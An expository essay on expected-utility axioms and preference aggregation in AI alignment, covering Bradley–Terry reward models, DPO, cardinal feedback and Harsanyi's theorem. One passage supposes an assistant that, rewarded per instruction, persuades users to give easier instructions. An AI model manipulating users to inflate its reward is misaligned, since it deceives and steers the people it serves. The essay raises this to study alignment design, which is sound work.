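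Armstrong also claims that building a utility function from human judgements itself violates independence. A system that learns from people sees only certain problems, and its programmers correct it using their own intuitions, so with different problems or programmers it would probably have learned a different function. This is a weakness, but it doesn't violate independence, which is a condition on preferences between lotteries and not on procedures for fitting a function to data. If the finished system maximises the expectation of the function it learned, it satisfies independence, even if the function is wrong.

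In a related argument, Armstrong confuses two ways of combining lotteries. Suppose someone values a lottery at its mean minus half its standard deviation. A certain 1 is then worth 1, and so is a fair coin that pays 0 or 4, which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. If the person also gets another such coin, flipped separately, the certain 1 plus a coin is worth 3 − 1 = 2, while the two coins together are worth 4 − 1.41 = 2.59. Armstrong concluded that two equally good lotteries had become unequal when combined with the same third lottery, and that this broke independence.

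But the person is now playing both lotteries at once and adding the payoffs. Independence concerns mixing, where chance decides which of two lotteries the person gets. The shopper from the shoe example is indifferent between a left shoe and a right shoe, but not once a left shoe is added to each, even though the shopper's preferences satisfy independence.

Armstrong's conclusion is still correct. If each option is replaced with a half chance of that option and a half chance of nothing, the certain 1 becomes an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The coin flip becomes a 1/4 chance of 4, worth 1 − 0.87 = 0.13. The two options were equally good before the mixing but aren't afterwards, so the person does violate independence.

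### Values without a common scale

Calculating expected utility first requires a number for every outcome, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that some values have no common scale. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may have no preference and yet not be indifferent. If they were indifferent, an extra $100 for staying would make them prefer to stay. If they have what the paper calls a preferential gap, the extra $100 makes staying better than it was but still not better than leaving.

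A utility function can't represent two outcomes as incomparable, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that have found such gaps in people's preferences, and suggest giving each outcome several numbers or a range instead of a single number. Reward models have the same problem because they give every response a single score, even if the rater had no view about which of two responses was better.

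Carlsmith gives a money pump for this case too. Let A be staying, A+ be staying with the extra $100, and B be leaving. A person with a gap might swap A+ for B, since neither is better, then swap B for A for the same reason, and then pay a dollar to get from A back to A+. Someone could avoid this by refusing all trades between incomparable options, but would then miss free improvements, such as going from A to A+ by way of B.

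Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply with a rule from Elliott Thornley, which Sami Petersen later made precise, that a person should never accept an option worse than one they have already turned down. Someone who has given up A+ for B will refuse A, which stops the money pump. The rule still permits the trades from A to B to A+, so it also answers Carlsmith's second complaint. However, whether the person accepts A now depends on what they turned down earlier, so they need to remember their past options. Johan Gustafsson's defence of the axioms, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as the most extensive of its kind, assumes that past options shouldn't matter in this way. Money pumps alone therefore can't settle the dispute over completeness, because it depends on whether that assumption is right.

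Carlsmith also argues that a person who refuses to compare two options lets something else decide between them, like the dog in the essay that chooses by drooling on one. This is somewhat persuasive when a person must choose, but it doesn't show that their values already ranked the options, because a person can pick one country over another without having discovered that it was better.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that many utility functions can't be maximised in a reasonable amount of time, and that almost any behaviour, including doing nothing, maximises some utility function. Carlsmith accepts that it can be hard to tell what something's preferences are, but replies that once we know them, fitting them to a utility function isn't trivial. No function can represent someone who prefers puppies to flowers, flowers to mud and mud to puppies. Both points are right, because the axioms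 greatly restrict preferences between given outcomes but barely restrict behaviour if we are free to invent the outcomes.

These gaps could be useful. Suppose an AI assistant earns a reward that depends on the user's current instruction and adds up its rewards over all instructions. Easy instructions bring more reward, so the assistant has a reason to persuade the user to give easier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an assistant whose preferences are complete over ways to carry out the same series of instructions but have gaps between outcomes that involve different series. It would try to do each task well without preferring one task to another. They acknowledged in 2024 that it was unclear how to build such a system at scale.

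### Goals in machine learning that break the axioms

Researchers sometimes set goals for AI systems that no expected utility can represent. One common type is to maximise one expected reward while keeping the expected value of another above a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate both independence and continuity. In an example with the same structure as theirs, an autonomous taxi should be as fast as possible, as long as its average safety margin isn't negative.

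| Way of driving | Speed | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0 |
| Reckless | 3 | −1 |
| Very cautious | 0 | 1 |

Careful driving is better than reckless driving because reckless driving breaks the limit. Suppose each is mixed with a 50% chance of very cautious driving. The careful mixture has an average speed of 0.5 and an average margin of 0.5. The reckless mixture has an average speed of 1.5 and an average margin of 0, so it is now allowed, and it ranks higher because it is faster. This reversal violates independence.

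Continuity fails because an option is ruled out if its average margin is even slightly negative. Suppose a skilled driver can reach a speed of 2 with a margin of 0. Skilled driving is better than careful driving, which is better than reckless driving. But adding any chance of reckless driving to skilled driving makes the average margin negative, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as careful driving.

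A designer who chose this goal might not want what it implies, since very cautious trips can offset reckless ones. If every trip has to be safe, the designer can give unsafe trips a very low utility and maximise expected utility. The case against expected utility is stronger where the designer cares about a probability itself, such as keeping the overall chance of an accident below 1%, because that probability is a property of the whole lottery rather than of any single outcome.

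Penalties for variance have a similar problem. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose it maximizes its average total reward minus three times the variance of that total. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2 and its score is 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1 and its score is 1. The agent therefore turns down the second reward whenever it received the first.

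Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal γ-indifference, and note that adding the first reward to the description of the state can fix it. A reward function can then produce the agent's behaviour, but the goal also violates independence. The agent prefers a certain total of 2 to a certain total of 1. By independence, it should prefer an even chance of 1 or 2 to a certain 1, but it doesn't. Buchak's rule never has this result. With r(p) = p², the even chance is worth 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25, which is more than the certain 1. People who want a cautious system can therefore reject expected utility without accepting a goal that leads the agent to give up free rewards.

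Entropy bonuses are a more common departure. Entropy measures how random a choice is, and developers often reward a system for keeping its choices random, which helps it explore. Suppose two actions are each worth 10. Under independence, choosing between them with equal probability is also worth 10. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, it is worth 10 + log 2 ≈ 10.69.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) makes the bonus compatible with independence by separating chance from choice. Independence applies when the environment determines the outcome, as in a coin flip. When the agent decides, the bonus is the value of being able to choose. Having options can be worth more than a lottery over the same outcomes because the agent could still change its mind.

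Pitis adds two conditions on what happens at a choice. Better actions must be more likely, and improving an action must never make the whole choice worse. The other condition has two parts. The relative chances of two actions must depend only on the difference between their values, and the chance of any action must depend only on how much value the agent would lose without it. Together with a few background assumptions, these conditions imply that an action with value Q has a probability proportional to exp(Q/k), for some positive number k, and that the choice as a whole is worth

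k log[exp(Q₁/k) + exp(Q₂/k) + …]

With k = 1 and two actions worth 10, this gives the 10.69 above. The result depends heavily on the second part of the last condition, as Pitis acknowledges, and that part is a strong assumption. Pitis also shows that a larger bonus never increases the ordinary expected return, so a designer who doesn't value the agent's freedom to choose for its own sake has no reason within this theory to include a bonus. The designer might still include one to aid learning.

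The result bears on chatbots because developers such as OpenAI, when they train on human feedback, penalize the model for drifting from the earlier model, and this penalty has nearly the same form as an entropy bonus. Pitis says that the penalty would need a modified version of the conditions, and warns that the conditions are unsuitable when options resemble one another. Suppose a language model has 11 equally good responses, ten of which paraphrase the same answer. The rule gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability. With k = 1, it also values the choice among all 11 at log 11 ≈ 2.4 more than a single response. A reader who cares only about the content has just two options, for which the bonus would be log 2 ≈ 0.69.

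## Whether comparisons give utilities a common unit

Raters who compare two responses say which one they prefer but not by how much, and a ranking alone isn't enough to decide between risky options. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 0, 1 and 3, and another scores them 0, 2 and 3. The two models agree on every comparison between answers. But an even chance of getting the worst or the best answer has an expected score of 1.5 under both models, so the first model ranks this gamble above the middle answer, which it scores 1, and the second ranks it below the middle answer, which it scores 2.

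More comparisons of the same kind don't show how much better one outcome is than another. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or a risky one with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. People who never make mistakes prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether the win is worth 1 or 100. The risk is worth taking only if the win is worth more than 10, so their answers can't show which action the agent should take.

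The forum post *Terminology suggestion* compares utility to temperature scales. As with those scales, the zero and the unit of the scores can be arbitrary, but the ratios between differences have to be right.

### When order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that developers often don't need to know the distances between rewards. A developer who generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score needs only the right order, so any score that rises with the true reward will work. This is correct for choosing among responses, but order is not enough for training a language model. One adjustment to the network can improve some answers and make others worse, so the sizes of the gains and losses matter.

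Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, observed such trade-offs in a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. On 100 comparisons kept out of training, the average fit improved, but it got worse for 27% of the prompts. They also give an example of how preference order leaves out the size of an improvement. Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B is better on two other prompts, by 0.2 each. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A is far more useful.

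"Beyond Ordinal Preferences: Why Alignment Needs Cardinal Human Feedback" proves that no algorithm that learns only which response is better on each prompt can always select the best model. Suppose one model is better on one prompt and a second model is better on another. Two developers might agree about both prompts but disagree about which matters more. They would supply identical data, so the algorithm would give them the same model, which one of them would consider the worse of the two. The proof holds even if the developers agree about every lottery over responses to a single prompt. Questions about gambles can therefore fix a unit of utility for each prompt without determining how those units compare across prompts.

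The theorem is about judgements without errors. The Bradley–Terry model gets its magnitudes from errors, so it might seem to escape.

### A unit of judgement noise

Sun and colleagues explain that the Bradley–Terry model assumes each response has a fixed utility, which each rater perceives with some personal error. The rater picks the response that looks better. The model also assumes that the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, which is the same for every pair of responses to every prompt. Errors often outweigh a small gap in utility and rarely outweigh a large one, so we can infer the size of the gap from the share of raters who choose each response.

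The word "standard" hides an important choice, because it sets the spread of the errors to one. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write down the more general case, in which the errors have a scale q that can differ between prompts:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)] / q))

Choices can be used to estimate only the utility gap between two options divided by q, the scale of the noise in those choices. If the gap and q both double, every choice probability stays the same. A developer who fits the model with q = 1 therefore measures each utility gap in units of the noise at that prompt.

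Suppose 80% of raters choose the better response. The fitted gap is log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, whatever the responses are about:

| What is wrong with the worse response | True gap | Noise scale | Raters who choose the better one | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typo | 1.39 | 1 | 80% | 1.39 |
| A dangerous dose | 139 | 100 | 80% | 1.39 |

The noise could easily be larger for the dose, since many raters don't know the right dose. Whitfill and Slocum make the same point with easy cases. Almost everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and accurate health advice to advice they can see is dangerous, so the two improvements look equally important.

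The unit of Bradley–Terry scores is less arbitrary than the unit of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. Multiplying those utilities by ten changes no choice between lotteries, but multiplying Bradley–Terry scores by ten raises the predicted chance that an option originally one point ahead wins from 73% to 99.995%. The choices therefore determine the scale of the scores, but only relative to the noise in those choices.

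How much stronger one preference is than another also depends on the distribution of the noise. A 99% preference is 3.3 times as strong as an 80% preference if the errors are logistic, but 2.8 times as strong if they are normal, which Sun and colleagues give as the main alternative.

### When frequencies measure strength

People make more mistakes when two options are close, which is a good reason to infer how strongly someone prefers an option from how often they choose it. Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, use this argument against models in which people err at a constant rate. They assume instead that the error in each judgement is drawn from the same bell curve, so a person is more likely to confuse two options when their utilities are closer.

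Comparisons give utilities a common unit if the noise in raters' choices has the same scale and a known shape everywhere. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of each choice are then proportional to the gap in utility, so a gap of two points represents a preference twice as strong as a gap of one point on any prompt. The developer gets cardinal utilities without asking raters for numbers. Uniform noise is plausible when the same raters spend similar effort on similar tasks, such as comparing summaries of news articles, but much less plausible when one dataset mixes spelling with medicine. Even with uniform noise, the developer has to assume that the strength of a preference between two responses offered with certainty also determines choices between gambles.

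Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice are the true gap multiplied by the rater's attention, plus any default tendency to choose one response. The scores are correct except for their unit if the rater has no default tendency and attends equally to every pair, but unequal attention can make even their order wrong.

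Xing's example has three responses, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. At one setting, raters choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 88% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time because the difference is hard to see. Raters prefer A to each of the others, but when every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by the sum of their win rates. That sum is 40% + 88% = 128% for B and 60% + 60% = 120% for A. The fitted model therefore ranks B first even though A has the highest true value, so the defence that only order matters also fails.

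Such a case can be detected in the data because Bradley–Terry scores require log odds to add up. The log odds of A over B plus those of B over C should equal those of A over C, but here the first two sum to 2.4 and the third is 0.4. Xing looked for the same inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous language models. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, inconsistent loops made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and Xing notes that pooling votes across people and prompts could cause it without any lapse of attention.

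This test also can't detect the problem with the typo and the dose. If all pairs of responses to one prompt share a noise scale, their log odds add up perfectly, whether that scale is 1 or 100. A reward model can therefore fit every choice and still have a different unit for each prompt.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analyze the dataset without assuming that true scores exist. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources, the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, and a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency among the preferred responses and its frequency among the rejected ones. A response that is three times as common among the preferred ones gets a score of log 3, or about 1.1. This score describes the dataset, and using it to measure how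 much better the response is requires a further assumption about noise.

When no set of scores fits, Pukdee and colleagues prove that training moves towards the closest choice probabilities the model can express, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. They checked this with simulated data. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was true and 6.6 when it was false. More data would shrink the error towards zero only when the model is true.

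### A free constant for each prompt

Raters usually compare responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score on one prompt changes none of these comparisons, so the data leave a free constant for each prompt.

These constants don't affect how models rank against each other. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all models identically if and only if one equals the other times a positive number, plus a constant that can differ between prompts. Every model answers every prompt, so the constants add the same amount to each model's total. But the positive number must be the same for all prompts, and it isn't when noise varies between prompts.

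The constants matter when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of the responses in a dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* with six reward models and 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Choosing 30% at random would give an average rating of 2.83. Choosing by the reward models' scores gave averages between 3.20 and 3.33, and choosing by the human ratings would give 3.73.

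Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then removed the constants by generating 12 further responses to each prompt and subtracting the average score of these from the scores of the original four. This left the order within every prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33. It fell by at least 0.15 for the three models that had learned only from comparisons, so their constants evidently contained useful information, even though the comparisons don't determine them. One network scores every prompt, so it probably applies what it learns about good responses on one prompt to others.

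A developer can use ratings to train a model toward a common scale across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on ratings of four responses to each of 5,239 prompts. One version had to match each prompt's average rating, another had to match averages shuffled between prompts, and a third ignored the averages. On new prompts, the larger model trained with the correct averages selected responses rated about 0.12 higher than the version that ignored them. That version was slightly better at ordering responses within a prompt, at 76.1% against 75.3%. In a separate experiment on 6,667 pairs, the model with correct averages selected responses rated 0.18 higher than a Bradley–Terry model did.

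Common benchmarks for reward models test only how a model ranks responses to the same prompt, so they can give a higher rating to the model whose scores are less comparable between prompts. As another remedy, Sun and colleagues recommend having raters compare responses to different prompts as well. This would fix the constants added to each prompt's scores relative to one another.

### Unanimous labels and the price of drift

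Inferring strength from how often something wins requires repeated judgements. Sun and colleagues describe a ranking of 130 language models that used 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. A typical dataset for training a reward model has half as many comparisons as responses, so each response is compared only once, with one other response. The winner therefore has a win rate of 100%, which corresponds to infinite log odds.

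The training penalty for a pair of responses is 0.13 when the winner's score leads by two points, 0.018 at four and 0.0025 at six, and it keeps falling as the lead grows. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) warn in *ResponseRank* that preference strength is hard to infer from choices alone when each comparison appears only once. The best-fitting scores are finite only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other, which is impossible if any response is unbeaten. In practice the gaps stay finite because developers stop training early or penalise large weights, and because a network tends to give similar responses similar scores. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on the developer's settings.

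The size of a gap also doesn't show how well it was measured. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on the same set of comparisons. A model trained on Anthropic's data had larger average gaps than one trained on a dataset called SHP (10.8 points versus 8.8) but predicted fewer choices correctly (74% versus 78%). By their measure, the SHP comparisons were more than four times as informative about the differences that mattered in the test.

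The scores then interact with β, the price of drifting from the earlier model. The best trade-off between score and drift multiplies the earlier odds of A against B by

exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β)

How much training shifts the odds between two responses depends only on the gap between their scores divided by β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Khorasani and colleagues describe β in DPO as the number that converts changes in the model's log probabilities into units of reward. Suppose the model gave two responses equally often before training, and their fitted scores differ by 1.39. With β = 1, the trained model favors the higher-scoring response by four to one, or 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one.

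Developers can tune β by trial and error to correct a unit that is wrong by the same factor everywhere, but not one that varies between prompts. With β = 1, the model in the earlier example gives the dangerous dose as often as it makes the typo, 20% of the time. With the true gap of 139, it would almost never give that dose. Lowering β to 0.1 would remove both errors, but the model would then change its behavior as much to avoid a typo as to avoid an overdose.

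### Asking people how much better

Whitfill and Slocum propose collecting cardinal feedback by asking raters how large each difference is. They took more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset, and asked five raters how much they would hypothetically pay to get one response instead of the other. If utility is linear in money, a $5 improvement is worth five $1 improvements on any prompt. Raters reported that each judgement took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, which affects how much weight each rater gets.

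They then changed DPO so that the gap between two responses had to match the stated amount, and compared the result with ordinary DPO. Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a rater could judge each model as a whole. In 90.3% of 401 such judgements, the method that used amounts selected a model the rater liked at least as much as the other, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. Since the method combines separate amounts from three prompts, its success is also modest evidence that these raters' preferences were roughly additive over prompts.

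The other results are harder to interpret. On new pairs, the new method predicted the stated amounts with 56% lower squared error than DPO. But DPO measures gaps in units of noise and the labels are in rescaled dollars, so the difference in units could account for part of the improvement. Whitfill and Slocum also object that the amounts don't follow a logistic curve, but the Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic curve for the errors in judging a given pair, not for the spread of gaps across thousands of pairs.

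In a simulation where a reward model called Skywork supplied the true gaps, the new method earned 50% more reward than DPO. This confirms that knowing the gaps helps, but not that people's stated amounts are the right gaps, especially as Skywork's reward models learn from pairwise comparisons.

With real amounts and full training, the two methods preferred the right response about equally often (51.6% for the new method and 51.1% for DPO). Weighting each pair by its stated amount raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. The new method did worse than DPO on differences of style (55.6% against 66.7%), as one would expect if it concentrated on larger improvements. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the new method won 5.9% of the time and DPO won 3.8%. Both rates are low, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether the method struck the right balance between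 prompts.

Money provides a common unit only for differences that raters notice. Someone who doesn't realise that a dose is dangerous won't pay much to correct it, so cardinal feedback doesn't solve Xing's problem of hidden differences. Whitfill and Slocum mention lotteries as another way to elicit magnitudes, which would bring the method closer to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The lotteries would have to mix responses to different prompts, because lotteries within each prompt don't determine the exchange rate between prompts.

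### Learning from signs of strength

Many datasets already record whether a preference is strong or weak. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) treats a "strong" preference as a utility gap above a fixed threshold. Labeling a preference as strong requires less of raters than giving a number. The threshold can serve as a common unit if raters mean the same thing by "strong" on every prompt.

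Khorasani and colleagues use such labels to separate the gap from the noise. Their method requires the preferred response to lead by a margin that grows with the stated strength, and it divides the remainder by a noise scale for the prompt:

(gap − margin) / q

Known margins make it possible, in principle, to calculate q from the scores. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with a margin of 1. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third leaves −1/q, because the gap from A to C is the sum of the other two gaps and cancels them. If the margin between A and C were 2, the margins would cancel too, and q would stay unknown. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, the scores determine q unless each response can be given a number such that the differences between these numbers equal all the margins.

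Actual data contain strength labels rather than these scores, and most prompts have only one pair. Khorasani and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the scale from features of the prompt, with predictions limited to between 0.5 and 2. They don't claim the network recovers the raters' noise, since it may also pick up task difficulty or errors in the models used to fit it. The limits are also much too narrow for the hundredfold difference between the typo and the dose.

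They tested a version of the method that also adjusts for response length on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. With another Skywork reward model as the judge on 800 prompts, it beat ordinary DPO 65.3% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the same method with a constant scale. The learned scale beat the constant scale directly 57.7% of the time. With GPT-4.1 as the judge on a different benchmark, the win rates against a fixed set of reference answers were 21.6% with the learned scale, 17.8% with the constant scale and 16.4% for DPO. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be luck.

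*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) anchors the scores with the labels "good", "normal" and "bad", which have the same meaning on every prompt. Its reward model predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, and training shifts probability towards the ratings that match the label. Across four model sizes, the labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points and lowered it on a fourth by 0.2 to 2.4. These benchmarks mostly test choosing between responses to the same prompt, where an absolute scale should help least. The labels can reduce the free constants, but they don't ensure that the steps from bad to normal and from normal to good are equal in utility.

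Kaufmann and colleagues make a weaker assumption and use only the order of the gaps. They sort comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, usually within a group such as one rater's judgements, and train the reward model to reproduce that order. Knowing which gap is larger is enough to distinguish the scores 0, 1 and 3 from 0, 2 and 3, because the larger gap is between the top two scores in the first set and the bottom two in the second. Under fairly mild assumptions, enough such judgements determine a utility function except for its zero and unit.

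In simulations where faster answers indicated stronger preferences, this method matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested three signs of preference strength on real comparisons of chatbot responses, with four raters for each pair and 30 training runs for each method. Response times didn't help, perhaps because the raters also had to answer other questions about each pair. The raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" added 0.6 percentage points on the benchmark RewardBench 2, which could be chance (p = 0.41). Agreement among the four raters added 3.0 points. Agreement is a choice frequency, so this result supports the view that choice frequencies carry information about preference strength. But if half the raters overlook a dangerous dose, a method based on agreement will also treat the preference against it as weak.

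## Whether the utilities of different people can be added

Suppose 60 people prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of utility, and 40 people prefer B to A by 10 units. Adding their utilities favours B by 400 to 60, although counting their choices favours A by 60 to 40. A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons has to settle such conflicts. The sum makes sense only if a unit represents the same amount of utility for everyone, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms leave each person's unit arbitrary. There is still a famous argument for adding utilities.

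### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the argument in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove a version of it with very little mathematics. It has three premises:

- Each person's evaluation of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- The overall evaluation, of what is better all things considered, satisfies them too.
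- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex-ante Pareto principle.

It follows that the overall utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of its utilities for the people involved.

In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example, Ann and Bob each like bananas best and coconuts least. On a scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana, say that Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.5. Overall utility runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. Now compare two coins. The first gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and coconuts to both on tails. The second gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut either way, and Bob has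 an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither of them cares which coin we flip, so by the Pareto principle the coins are equally good overall. Taking expected utilities and doubling gives

U(apple, strawberry) = U(apple, coconut) + U(coconut, strawberry)

This is the sun-and-sandwich test applied to people instead of features. One person's preferences over features can reasonably fail the test, but the Pareto principle requires the overall evaluation across people to pass it.

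The rest of the proof finds the two terms. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's evaluation matters, so giving her an apple is as good as giving her a 60% chance of a banana. If a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob is worth 0.7 overall, Ann's apple contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann must then be worth 0.3, so Bob's strawberry contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Together, the apple and the strawberry are worth 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57.

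People who care about equality may reject the step with the coins, because the first coin always leaves Ann and Bob with similar luck, while the second always leaves one of them with a coconut and the other with something better. Others reject independence for the overall evaluation. If Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single kidney, flipping a coin seems fairer than simply giving it to one of them, but independence implies that the two are equally good. Both objections assume that something matters besides how each person evaluates their own prospects, which the Pareto principle and expected utility together rule out.

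### Where the weights come from

The theorem proves that weights exist but doesn't determine their values. The weights 0.7 and 0.3 came from a judgement about how much Ann's banana matters compared with Bob's. If we multiply Ann's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, the weighted sum stays the same. So the theorem can't establish that the 40 people who prefer B by 10 care ten times as much as the 60 who prefer A by 1.

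Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem involves comparing different people's wellbeing. John Broome held that it presupposes such comparisons, and Richard Jeffrey held that it implies them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Jacob Nebel that it does neither, because the weights convert everyone's utilities into overall utility before we add them. Harsanyi thought that anyone who accepts the theorem's premises must at least act as if they were making such comparisons. If we can compare levels of wellbeing between people, we can fix the weights by adding the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. Everyone then gets the same utility function of wellbeing.

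Even then, the numbers might not measure wellbeing. Amartya Sen made this point against Harsanyi, and Broome calls it the standard objection. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. Two people with 5 units each have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of 3.16. Total wellbeing is 10 in both cases, so classical utilitarians would rank them equally, but the sum of utilities gives priority to people who are worse off.

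One reply is Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one lottery is better for a person than another exactly when its expected wellbeing is higher. Utility and wellbeing would then differ only by a positive affine transformation. But the hypothesis implies that an even chance of doubling your wellbeing or losing it all is as good for you as keeping what you have, which Broome finds implausible at first sight. Broome and Hilary Greaves have suggested a different defence. Differences in wellbeing may be indefinite until we choose a measure, just as "twice the size" could refer to a box's side, face or volume. Behaviour towards risk is a natural measure, and using it makes the sum of utilities a sum of wellbeing partly by definition. Even without any such reply, the theorem implies that an evaluator who is cautious about risks to one person's wellbeing must be equally averse to inequality between people.

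### What a pooled score measures

A reward model's training data doesn't include the 1s and 10s. If all 100 people always choose the response they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and its score is log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 higher than B's. The scores would be the same if the 40 people who prefer B preferred it by 1,000.

Errors change this, because people make fewer of them when their preference is stronger. Suppose everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with utility measured in units of noise. The 60 then choose A only 73% of the time, while the 40 almost never do. A wins 44% of the comparisons, and the fitted score favours B, as the sum does. But a person can't choose B more than 100% of the time, so strengthening a preference soon has little effect on the comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people prefer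 one option by 1 and 30% prefer the other by a much larger amount M. The first option wins at least 0.7 × 73% = 51% of comparisons, so it gets the higher score however large M becomes. With M = 10, the first option's average utility is 2.3 lower than the second's.

Aouad and colleagues aim for average utility, citing Harsanyi as the justification. They prove that standard training recovers a weighted average of people's utilities when utilities are linear in the features of responses and the differences between responses follow a bell curve. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over comparisons, where p is the chance that they choose the first option. This product is about 0.2 when p is 73% and 0.00005 when p is 99.995%, so the people who care most get very little weight.

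Their remedy is to train the score only to put as many pairs as possible in the order people chose, ignoring margins. This recovers the order of average utilities if people's departures from the average are symmetric. With simulated people modelled on real ones, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It can't help in the 70–30 example, where the departures are asymmetric and the majority's option wins most comparisons.

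### Borda count

With more than two responses, a response's pooled score depends on which other responses people compare it with. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that, if every pair is compared equally often and each response can have its own score, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of winning against the others.

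*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the fitted scores put responses in the same order as their actual win rates. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, since otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. A response with a higher score has a higher average predicted win rate, and therefore a higher actual win rate.

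We can add a third response, C, to the opening example. The 60 rank the responses A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Giving each person a utility of 1 for their first choice, ½ for their second and 0 for their last, then averaging over people, produces the same averages. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that a Borda count is the average, over people, of how high the response stands in each person's ranking. So pooled feedback does add people's utilities, but it counts one place in the ranking as the same amount of utility for everyone, however much that place matters to them.

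That unit depends on which responses are in the dataset. If ten paraphrases of C replaced the single C, B's average win rate would rise to 95% and A's would stay at 60%. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, so near-copies hardly change the scores. The developer then has to decide which responses count as similar.

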